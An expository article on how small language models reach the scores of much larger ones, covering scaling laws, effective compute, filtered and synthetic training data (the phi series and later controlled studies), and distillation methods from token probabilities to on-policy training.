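# Small models that match larger ones through curated data and distillation

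## Model size, training compute and effective compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Chatbots, coding assistants and systems that solve competition mathematics run on language models. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

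Other developers train much smaller models on carefully filtered text, on text that other models wrote, or directly on the outputs of a larger model. Some of these small models now score as well on hard tests as models hundreds of times their size. Many forecasts of AI progress rest on estimates of how much computation a given ability takes, and each small model that reaches an old score with less computation lowers those estimates.

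### Parameters and the stages of training

A model's size is the number of its parameters, or weights, which are the values adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. There is no agreed cutoff for "small", but a model with a few billion parameters, which runs on a single graphics card, is small by any common definition.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half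 would have a loss of 0.69, and a lower loss means better prediction. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple automatic check can score verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known results or programs with tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which a model attempts one problem four times and receives rewards of 1,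 0, 0.5 and 1. The method compares each attempt with the group's average, which gives weights of about +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. The algorithm therefore makes the two correct attempts more likely, the wrong one much less likely and the half-credit one slightly less likely. If all four attempts had failed, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

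Many recent gains come from models that write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before an answer. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, is one of the main ways to improve these traces. A developer can also skip the trial and error by using distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher).

### Training compute and the scaling law

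Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual estimate. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

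C ≈ 6ND,

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model of 7 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP. For comparison, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness* (2024): about 4 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and somewhere between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

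Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power of parameter count, dataset size and training compute, as long as the other two are not limiting it. The exponents are small, at 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute if the law held that far. The relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it convenient for forecasters to extend, but it is a fit to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope differs from one regime to another.

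The recipe changed in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on a larger model and little of it on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their version of the law is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the loss, E the floor, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. They tested it with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of the 280 billion in DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and trained it on four times as much text. By the 6ND rule the two cost the same. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests.

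Model size and training compute are different things, and a smaller model can outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. It also takes less compute to run, since the compute needed to generate each token rises with the number of parameters. A developer who expects many users therefore has reason to train a small model on far more text than the scaling law gives as optimal for training compute. The law predicts loss, an average over ordinary text, which is only loosely linked to whether a model can solve a given olympiad problem.

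### Effective compute

Chinchilla's advantage came from a better division of the same budget. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that switching to the new recipe cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Raw FLOP counts miss gains of this kind, and effective compute is the attempt to include them. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI gives the definition:

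effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute.

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute a reference year's methods would need to reach the same performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, and 2023 methods would have needed ten times as much to train an equally good one. The gain is 10, so the effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. The developer could instead use the gain to match a 2023 model with a tenth of its compute.

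Ho and colleagues built the gain from better methods into the scaling law. They replaced the parameter count N with an effective count, N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ the reference year and a the rate of improvement, and did the same for the token count D. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates multiply. If better methods make each parameter worth 1.5 times as much every year and each token worth twice as much, effective compute triples annually with the same actual compute. They fitted the model to scores on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection, and deliberately covered only pre-training.

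The Epoch AI essay defines software progress more broadly, as better algorithms or better data, and counts filtered data, synthetic data (text that a model wrote or rewrote) and distillation as sources of it. On that definition, when a developer distils a student model with a thousandth of the compute used to train its teacher, the saving counts towards the efficiency term.

The definition also needs a fixed level of performance for the comparison. In an earlier study of image recognition, Epoch AI found that such estimates can differ by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Old methods reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, but they may not reach a hard one at any plausible scale, in which case nearly all of the improvement is attributed to the new methods.

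Forecasters like effective compute because it puts hardware, spending and algorithmic gains on one scale. They work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so they can add growth rates instead of multiplying them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, starts from three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 and calls conservative. In orders of magnitude, the three factors are 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48, or a little over one a year. At the rounded rate, effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

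Efficiency is the largest of the three terms and the only one that purchase records don't show. If it actually grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the total would drop to a factor of about 5.6 a year, and the forecast for a decade out would be about a thousand times lower.

Aschenbrenner's essay did the same kind of accounting, which he called "counting the OOMs". He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more raw compute than GPT-2 (3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude), and that better algorithms added another one to two orders of magnitude. He projected that effective compute would grow by a further factor of about 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4, and argued from this that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He counted gains from chain-of-thought prompting, tools and reinforcement learning from human feedback separately, as "unhobbling", so his definition of effective compute is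 narrower than Epoch AI's.

Effective compute has since become a standard input to models and forecasts of AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses it as its core variable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task AI agents can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses effective compute to measure progress in the first year after AI systems fully automate research inside an AI company, with a median guess of about six orders of magnitude.

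### The argument from small models

If a small model can match a large one, some of the compute used to train the large one looks unnecessary in hindsight. It could be unnecessary in different senses, and one argument about which sense applies has five steps.

1. Small models now equal much larger ones on hard tasks.
2. So the skills behind those results fit in few parameters.
3. Earlier models of that size, which developers trained on ordinary web text, did not acquire the skills. Later ones did, with data or training signals that larger models supplied.
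4. So it took scale to discover the skills, and it does not take scale to hold them.
5. So the compute first spent on a capability overstates what the capability costs afterwards, and efficiency measured on the followers overstates progress at the frontier.

Step 4 is the discovery claim, and two routes lead to it.

In July 2024, just after OpenAI released the compact GPT-4o mini, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, bet on models that think well and are "very very small", according to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*. But he wrote, in a post that Simon Willison's blog reproduces, that models must "first get larger before they can get smaller". Pre-training in effect teaches a model to recite arbitrary passages of the internet. Models get remarkably good at this, down to the hashes of common numbers, and Karpathy thought most of that effort wasteful.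 On the web, though, demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge, so a developer cannot simply collect the thinking without the rest. He argued that a large model is needed to rewrite the text into a better form.

He described the process as a staircase, in which each model helps generate the training data for the next until the result is a "perfect training set". He said a model the size of GPT-2 trained on that set would be strong by 2024 standards, though it might score slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, because it would not retain every chemistry fact.

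The other route involves reinforcement learning, where a small model may have the capacity for a skill but fail at exploration, which means producing some attempts that deserve a reward. If a large model solves a problem once in ten tries and a small one once in a million, reinforcement learning gives the small model almost nothing to learn from, because nearly all its attempts score zero. But the large model's correct solutions are ordinary text, so the small model can train on them directly.

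Developers already organise their work this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a compute-intensive model that "explores and verifies" and a distilled one that executes quickly. The report on *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), a family of models for robots and other physical agents, describes a similar process in three stages. Reinforcement learning extends what the large model can do, fine-tuning on its best reasoning traces consolidates the gain, and distillation then transfers the result to the compact model. The report calls this last stage the bridge from "capability discovery in the large model" to use in the small one.

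Each step relies on an unstated assumption. Going from step 1 to step 2 assumes that equal scores reflect equal skill rather than familiarity with one style of test question. Going from step 3 to step 4 assumes that only a larger model could have supplied the missing data, and not human authors, a different training method, or the small model itself with more attempts.

The estimated efficiency gain from distillation depends on which compute is counted. Suppose a teacher was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a small base model with 10²³, and a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ then teaches the small model to match the teacher on mathematics. If only the fine-tuning run is counted (the marginal compute), the small model appears four orders of magnitude more efficient than the teacher. Including the base model's training reduces the gain to two orders of magnitude. The lineage compute, which also includes training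 the teacher and generating its text, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so on that count the first small model saves nothing. Savings appear when other developers reuse the same teacher.

Followers can copy a stronger model, and their yearly saving in compute is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in what a fixed amount of compute achieves at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. A forecaster who multiplies the compute of next year's largest training run by the four orders of magnitude measured on the student will overstate that run's effective compute, because it has no teacher.

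## Curated and synthetic training data

A stronger model can help train a small one by preparing its pre-training text rather than supplying answers for it to copy. It can pick out the good parts of the web, rewrite existing pages or write new ones. Most recipes for small models combine filtering, rewriting and generation, and developers often call all the results "high-quality data". The three operations differ in where the content comes from, and so in how much knowledge the stronger model must supply.

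### Filtering, rewriting and generating

Filtering discards most of a collection of human-written text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Microsoft Research used it to train phi-1, a small model that writes Python code. The team started with more than 35 billion tokens of Python files and pages from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Much of this was poor teaching material, such as files that made sense only alongside other files, long lists of constants, and settings for windows and buttons. The team asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 samples by their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a random forest, a statistical classifier that takes little compute, to predict GPT-4's ratings, and used it to filter the whole collection down to about 6 billion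 tokens.

GPT-4 labelled roughly 0.3% of the files, and those labels determined which of the rest were used to train phi-1. The team measured the effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a short Python function that is then tested automatically. A model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.2% when trained on the unfiltered files, even after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered files reached 17.7% in well under half as many steps. Filtering can also skew the mix of topics. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) found in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that classifiers trained on about a million labels from a language model favoured pages full of scientific and technical keywords. The team had to build a separate pipeline to bring back pages on arts, history and travel.

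Rewriting changes the form of a page but keeps its content. The developer prompts a language model to turn the page into, for example, a list of questions and answers or a word problem with a worked solution. The developer then adds the new version to the training text, usually alongside a large amount of unmodified web text. The developer may ask for the key facts or for clear steps, but the language model determines which facts are included and which steps are spelled out. The small model learns these choices along with the content.

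To create synthetic training data for phi-4, Abdin and colleagues split pages into passages and scored each for its factual and reasoning content. A model then turned chains of deduction in the text into questions with answers, and a model criticised and revised the drafts. For code, a model wrote the request that would have led to an existing program, and the team kept the pair only if code generated from that request closely matched the original.

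In generation, the developer supplies only a topic or a short excerpt as a seed, and the model writes most of the content. The main difficulty is getting varied text, because a language model favours the most probable continuation, so a million requests for a Python exercise produce many near-copies. Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and the intended reader to get just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks from GPT-3.5, and varied the function names to get about 880,000 exercises. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, seeded their generator with 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the output. Varying the style and the audience improved the models, while too many texts on the same topic could make them worse.

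Checking is easier when the task has a definite answer. Abdin and colleagues ran generated code against tests. For questions without a reliable answer, they had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers varied widely. For the rest, they used the most common answer as the answer key.

Part of the benefit of curated and synthetic data is that the small model trains on less boilerplate. Abdin and colleagues argue that the order of the text also matters. People often write the answer to a maths problem before the working, because they can go back and edit, so a model in pre-training has to predict the answer before it has seen any working. Text from a language model avoids this problem because the model produced each token from the ones before it. They also argue that a model that has seen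 a fact only in forum posts will assign it a low probability in a chat, and that rewriting the fact in the style of a chat answer makes it easier to retrieve.

Repeating good synthetic text can also help a model more than adding fresh web text. Abdin and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same total number of tokens. One run went through a fixed set of synthetic text 12 times, and the other went through it 4 times and made up the difference with fresh web pages. The 12-pass run scored higher on MMLU at each model size they tried.

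### From TinyStories to phi-4

The phi models grew out of an experiment with children's stories. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To keep the stories varied, they gave the model randomly chosen words to use in each one. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, learned to write several consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Models with around 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. The stories cover a narrow range of subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder skills, but it showed that the size a model needs for fluent English depends heavily on its training data.

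Phi-1 applied the idea to code. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was pre-trained with about eight passes over roughly 7 billion tokens of filtered code and synthetic textbooks, which took less than four days on eight graphics cards. By the 6ND rule, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Phi-1 scored 29% on HumanEval after pre-training, and fine-tuning on fewer than 180 million tokens of exercises raised its score to 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a training set of a trillion tokens, scored 33.6% and used more than 200 times the compute, assuming one pass over its data. GPT-3.5, which generated phi-1's synthetic data, scored 47%.

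Those exercises resemble HumanEval problems, so Gunasekar and colleagues checked for overlap. A search for shared runs of 13 words found four matches, all false alarms. They then looked for looser similarities in the structure of the code and in its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning. They deleted up to 354,000 exercises that resembled a test problem and retrained the model. The score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a more helpful prompt.

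They concluded that contamination did not explain the result, and the retraining does make plain copying unlikely. But under the broadest definition of similarity, 48 of the 164 problems did not resemble any of the exercises, and phi-1 solved 29.2% of those while StarCoder solved 31.2%. All of phi-1's lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises. On 50 new problems, written by a separate team and graded by GPT-4, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. These samples are small, and StarCoder also did better on problems that resembled the exercises than on those that did not. Phi-1 had learned one kind of task extremely well with little training compute, but on other problems it had not clearly overtaken StarCoder, a model twelve times its size.

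The next model, phi-1.5, was the same size and went beyond code. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), by Li and colleagues, compares three versions of it: one trained only on filtered web text, one trained without any web text, and one trained on both kinds of data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the models could write code to solve, the three scored under 3%, 40.2% and 44.6% respectively. On HumanEval they scored 17.2%, 34.1% and 41.4%. The filtered web text was good enough for the web-only version to beat other models of its size, in one case with 15% of the other model's web data. But it gave the model almost no ability to solve word problems, which the model learned from the model-written text instead. The discovery claim is meant to explain this pattern.

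By phi-3, training had two phases. The first used most of the tokens and was largely filtered web text, and the second was mainly synthetic. Abdin and colleagues then tested the limits of synthetic data by training a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Compared with the similar-sized phi-3-medium, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. When rewritten web pages made up half the mix, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points.

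So phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, kept some real text. Its pre-training ran for about 10 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

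Phi-4 trained on each filtered web page about once and each piece of synthetic text about 14 times. In shorter trial runs, models trained on a larger share of synthetic text scored slightly higher on average, but Abdin and colleagues gave up that gain for better factual recall. By the 6ND rule, phi-4's pre-training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times as much as phi-1's and nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3. This figure excludes the compute used to generate the data.

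The phi team said its earlier models largely distilled GPT-4's abilities, but claimed that phi-4 went beyond this. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 50.6% for its teacher, GPT-4o, and 80.4% on MATH against 74.6%. It also did well on competition papers that appeared after the team had collected its training data. GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 of the 13 tests in the comparison.

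A student model can beat its teacher on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a teacher gets a problem right 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, at least three out of five will be right about 68% of the time, so a student trained on majority answers gets better data than the teacher produces in a single attempt. Using tests to reject faulty code also improves the data. In phi-4's post-training, Abdin and colleagues generated and checked many completions from each point to find individual tokens at which the chance of a correct solution jumped or dropped, then trained the model to prefer the better token. All of these methods need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which may be why phi-4's wins over GPT-4o are in science and mathematics.

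### Controlled comparisons

Each phi model changed many things at once, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. Later studies held the student and its training budget fixed and varied the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Hugging Face, is the broadest comparison of rewriting methods. Its standard student had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text. Training on DCLM, the best existing web collection in the comparison, gave an average score of 13.77 out of 100 across 12 tests. Scores this low are normal for such short training.

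The instruction in the prompt mattered most. Turning pages into maths problems gave an average score of 15.31, tables 14.83, question lists 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.14, which is worse than the plain web text of DCLM. Much of the gain from structured formats came from reading comprehension. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of this gain may come from text that resembles the tests rather than from better data in general. The structured formats did worse than web text on everyday common sense.

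A larger generator mostly didn't help. The table shows average scores for students of four sizes, with versions of Google's Gemma 3 model as the generator:

| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
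| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Scores improve clearly when the generator grows from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but show no consistent trend beyond that. Repeating runs with different random seeds moved the results by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the 12-billion-parameter generator's 0.21-point lead with the largest student is too small to mean much. One elaborate prompt, which has the generator plan before it rewrites, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

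The variety of a generator's output mattered more than its size. Of six generators with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 produced the best training data, even though only 68% of its maths rewrites had a complete solution. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the format every time in the same sample but produced worse training data. In a larger audit, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs opened with the same word. Hugging Face used SmolLM2 to rewrite web pages into 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, made with a 70-billion-parameter model, took around 352,000 GPU-hours.

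*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found a similar limit at a slightly larger rewriter size. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but going up to 70 billion parameters brought no further gain. When the text was rewritten as clean, encyclopedic prose, the 70-billion-parameter model's versions were consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

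Both teams tested generator size only on rewriting, where the source page supplies the facts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the generator had to write about a topic from its own knowledge, and text from GPT-4o was more diverse and trained better small models than text from GPT-3.5. The two models differ in more than size, but the result is consistent with a generator needing scale to come up with content and much less to reformat it. If so, rewriting gives little support to the idea that a small model needs a much larger one to write its data, since a 1-billion-parameter generator worked for a student six times its size. Filtering did rely on a larger model, because the pages that Niklaus and colleagues rewrote by default had passed a classifier that used quality scores from a 70-billion-parameter model.

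In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues at Tencent (2026) studied how training text is put together. For each of 15,387 academic subjects, their pipeline searched a large text collection and sorted the results by topic. A model then planned a table of contents, a second check rejected about 8% of the plans, and another model wrote each section from retrieved passages. The pipeline produced 686,000 textbooks totaling 32 billion tokens.

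The books were used in mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on a selected mix of data. The student was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (3 billion out of 30 billion). Books made up 8% of the 200 billion mid-training tokens, and only that portion changed between runs. The student averaged 55.9 on 28 tests with whole synthetic textbooks, 54.9 with the same books cut into separate sections, and 54.9 with sections from different books joined to the same length. It averaged 54.7 with source documents rewritten one by one and 54.8 with ordinary human-written books. Without the book structure, synthetic text was no better than real books. A one-point gain from single training runs is modest evidence, although whole textbooks also did better in a smaller check on Llama 3.

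### How much real text to keep

Synthetic text on its own does worse than a mixture in most of these experiments. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens, and measured their loss on ordinary English text. Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on raw web pages, and training only on generated textbooks was clearly worse. At large data budgets, a mixture of one part rewritten text to two parts web text reached the same loss as web text alone with five to ten times fewer tokens. For a model of fixed size, compute falls by the same factor, so the mixture alone would be worth 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude of effective compute. The factor is large partly because the loss curve is flat at these budgets, so even a small drop in loss takes a lot of extra web text to match.

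Kang and colleagues also tested shares of synthetic text from 0 to 100% to find the best mix. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale, though it generally stayed below the share for rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues found a much higher optimum, between 60% and 80%, and Phi-4 used 55%, not counting synthetic code. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different evaluations. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, which favours training on ordinary text. The other teams used tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are closer in form to the synthetic data. The web data also differed, since Kang and colleagues mixed in unfiltered pages and Niklaus and colleagues used only the better ones.

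A theoretical result suggests that any fixed share of synthetic data has a lasting cost. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied a much simpler learner that fits a linear rule to data one example at a time. Real examples follow the true rule w₁, and synthetic ones follow a slightly wrong rule w₂, as if a biased teacher had labelled them. If a share p of the examples is synthetic and the two kinds arrive mixed together, then with more and more data the learner settles on

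w = w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁).

If the true slope is 2, the teacher's slope is 2.5 and 40% of the data is synthetic, the learner ends up at 2.2, and more data with the same mix won't change that. The leftover error is proportional to p²(w₂ − w₁)², where p is the synthetic share, w₁ is the true slope and w₂ is the teacher's slope, so halving the synthetic share cuts the error to a quarter. Li and Zou show that the order of training can remove this error. If the learner trains on all the synthetic data first and then on real data, the synthetic data only sets the starting point, and enough real data corrects the error. Whether this beats training on the real data alone depends on how far off the teacher is, how noisy the labels are and how much synthetic data there is.

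Experiments with language models only partly support this. In Kang and colleagues' fits, every mixture with web text had a lower estimated floor than raw web text alone. Their generated textbooks fit the theory better, since a mix with two-thirds textbooks did worse than plain web text. The difference may arise because Li and Zou treat real data as an unbiased sample of the target. Unfiltered web pages have many faults, so a mixture could be closer to the target than either source. The right training order also depends on the goal. Phi-3's developers trained it on web text first and mostly synthetic text second, the reverse of Li and Zou's fix, but they wanted reasoning skill more than a good fit to the web.

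In Li and Zou's analysis, a larger model can also make the damage from mixed training worse. Kang and colleagues found a hint of this in practice: when they held the amount of text at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as the models grew. A two-thirds share of rewritten text did slightly better than a one-third share when the models trained on more data, but slightly worse in larger models. Both shares still beat web text alone. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, so it is far from established that the trend holds for frontier models. If it does, a data recipe that saves a factor of five on a small model may save less on a large one.

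## Distillation from a larger model

Besides preparing training data for a small model, a strong model can act as a teacher whose outputs the small model trains to reproduce. The teacher can assign probabilities to existing text, write its own text, or score text that the small model writes. These methods require different access to the teacher, which limits the teachers a developer can use.

### Matching token probabilities

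In ordinary pre-training, the target at each position is the single token that came next. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a small network could learn from all the probabilities a larger network produces. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the version that developers use for language models. The teacher reads the training text and produces a number zᵢ, the logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with an added setting τ, the temperature:

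pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

At τ = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens get more weight. The student's loss at that position is

L = −τ² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where q is the student's distribution at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when q equals p, and the factor τ² keeps the training updates at a similar size when the temperature changes. A developer can also blend this loss with the ordinary one.

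Suppose the training text contains "She poured the milk into the cup", and only three tokens in the vocabulary could end the sentence. The teacher's logits are 4 for "cup", 2 for "bowl" and −1 for "engine".

| Token | Ordinary target | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 0.876 | 0.690 |
| bowl | 0 | 0.118 | 0.254 |
| engine | 0 | 0.006 | 0.057 |

Suppose two students both give "cup" a probability of 0.876. One gives "bowl" 0.118 and "engine" 0.006, and the other reverses those two probabilities. The ordinary loss on this sentence is 0.13 for both, because it depends only on the probability of "cup". The distillation loss at τ = 1 is 0.40 for the first student and 0.74 for the second, so training pushes the second student to learn that people are more likely to pour milk into a bowl than into an engine. A student could also learn this from ordinary text, but it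 would need many similar sentences, because at these probabilities "bowl" appears in about one in eight of them and "engine" in about one in 170.

Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, and using the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best blend. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Some think the student learns from the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers, as in the milk example, while others think the soft targets mainly reduce noise in training.

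The method needs the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and both models must use the same tokenizer. That rules out many of the strongest teachers. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that companies often do not release the logits of proprietary models, and that different model families use different tokenizers.

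### Training on the teacher's reasoning traces

Text has neither problem, so most distillation of reasoning uses it. The developer collects questions, with known answers where possible, and the teacher writes a reasoning trace and a final answer for each. In the standard recipe, the developer throws out every trace whose answer is wrong and fine-tunes the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss,

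L = −Σ log P(trace, answer | question),

where P is the student's probability and the sum runs over the examples that passed the check. The student needs no new algorithm, because the teacher's text simply takes the place of human text.

This roughly matches the teacher's probabilities, because each token the teacher writes is a random draw from its distribution. A thousand draws in the milk example would give about 876 cups, 118 bowls and 6 engines. A long trace has far too many possible forms for a few draws to cover, but several traces per question still show the student more of the teacher's distribution than one does. The answer check then changes the target from the teacher's whole distribution to its correct traces. This is one way a student can outperform its teacher, as phi-4 did on some tests.

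Pre-training on synthetic text overlaps with distillation. Busbridge and colleagues note that people also call training on sampled text "synthetic data" or "hard distillation". Phi-1 learned from GPT-3.5's textbooks with the same loss that a student uses on reasoning traces. A student copies more of the teacher from a generated textbook than from a rewritten web page, and most from a reasoning trace, which is the teacher's full response to the kind of question the student will later face. A broad definition of distillation covers all of these and clearly excludes only training on filtered human text.

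### On-policy distillation

Both methods train the student on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not have written. The chance that a 500-token trace contains no such token is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Almost every trace therefore leads the student into text unlike its training data, and it has had no practice at recovering from there.

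On-policy distillation trains on the student's own text. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that acts.) The student answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token, given everything the student wrote before it. Each token then gets the score

log p − log q,

where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q the student's. The algorithm adjusts the student to make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If an untrained student gives each of the three tokens in the milk example a probability of one third, "cup" scores +0.97, "bowl" −1.03 and "engine" −4.03.

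The method resembles reinforcement learning, but the teacher replaces the answer check and scores every token, which makes the feedback much denser. A student that never reaches the right answer still gets a signal about where it went wrong, whereas it would learn nothing from an answer check.

Matching the teacher's probabilities on existing text penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely, whereas on-policy training penalises it for writing text the teacher rates as unlikely. On-policy training therefore lets the student learn one approach that it can carry out and drop the others, which should suit a student too small to learn everything the teacher can do.

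| Method | Who writes the text | What the student trains to match | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Usually people | The teacher's probability for every token | Full probabilities, same tokenizer |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher | The tokens the teacher wrote | Its text only |
| On-policy | The student | The teacher's probabilities on the student's text | Probabilities for text the student supplies, same tokenizer |

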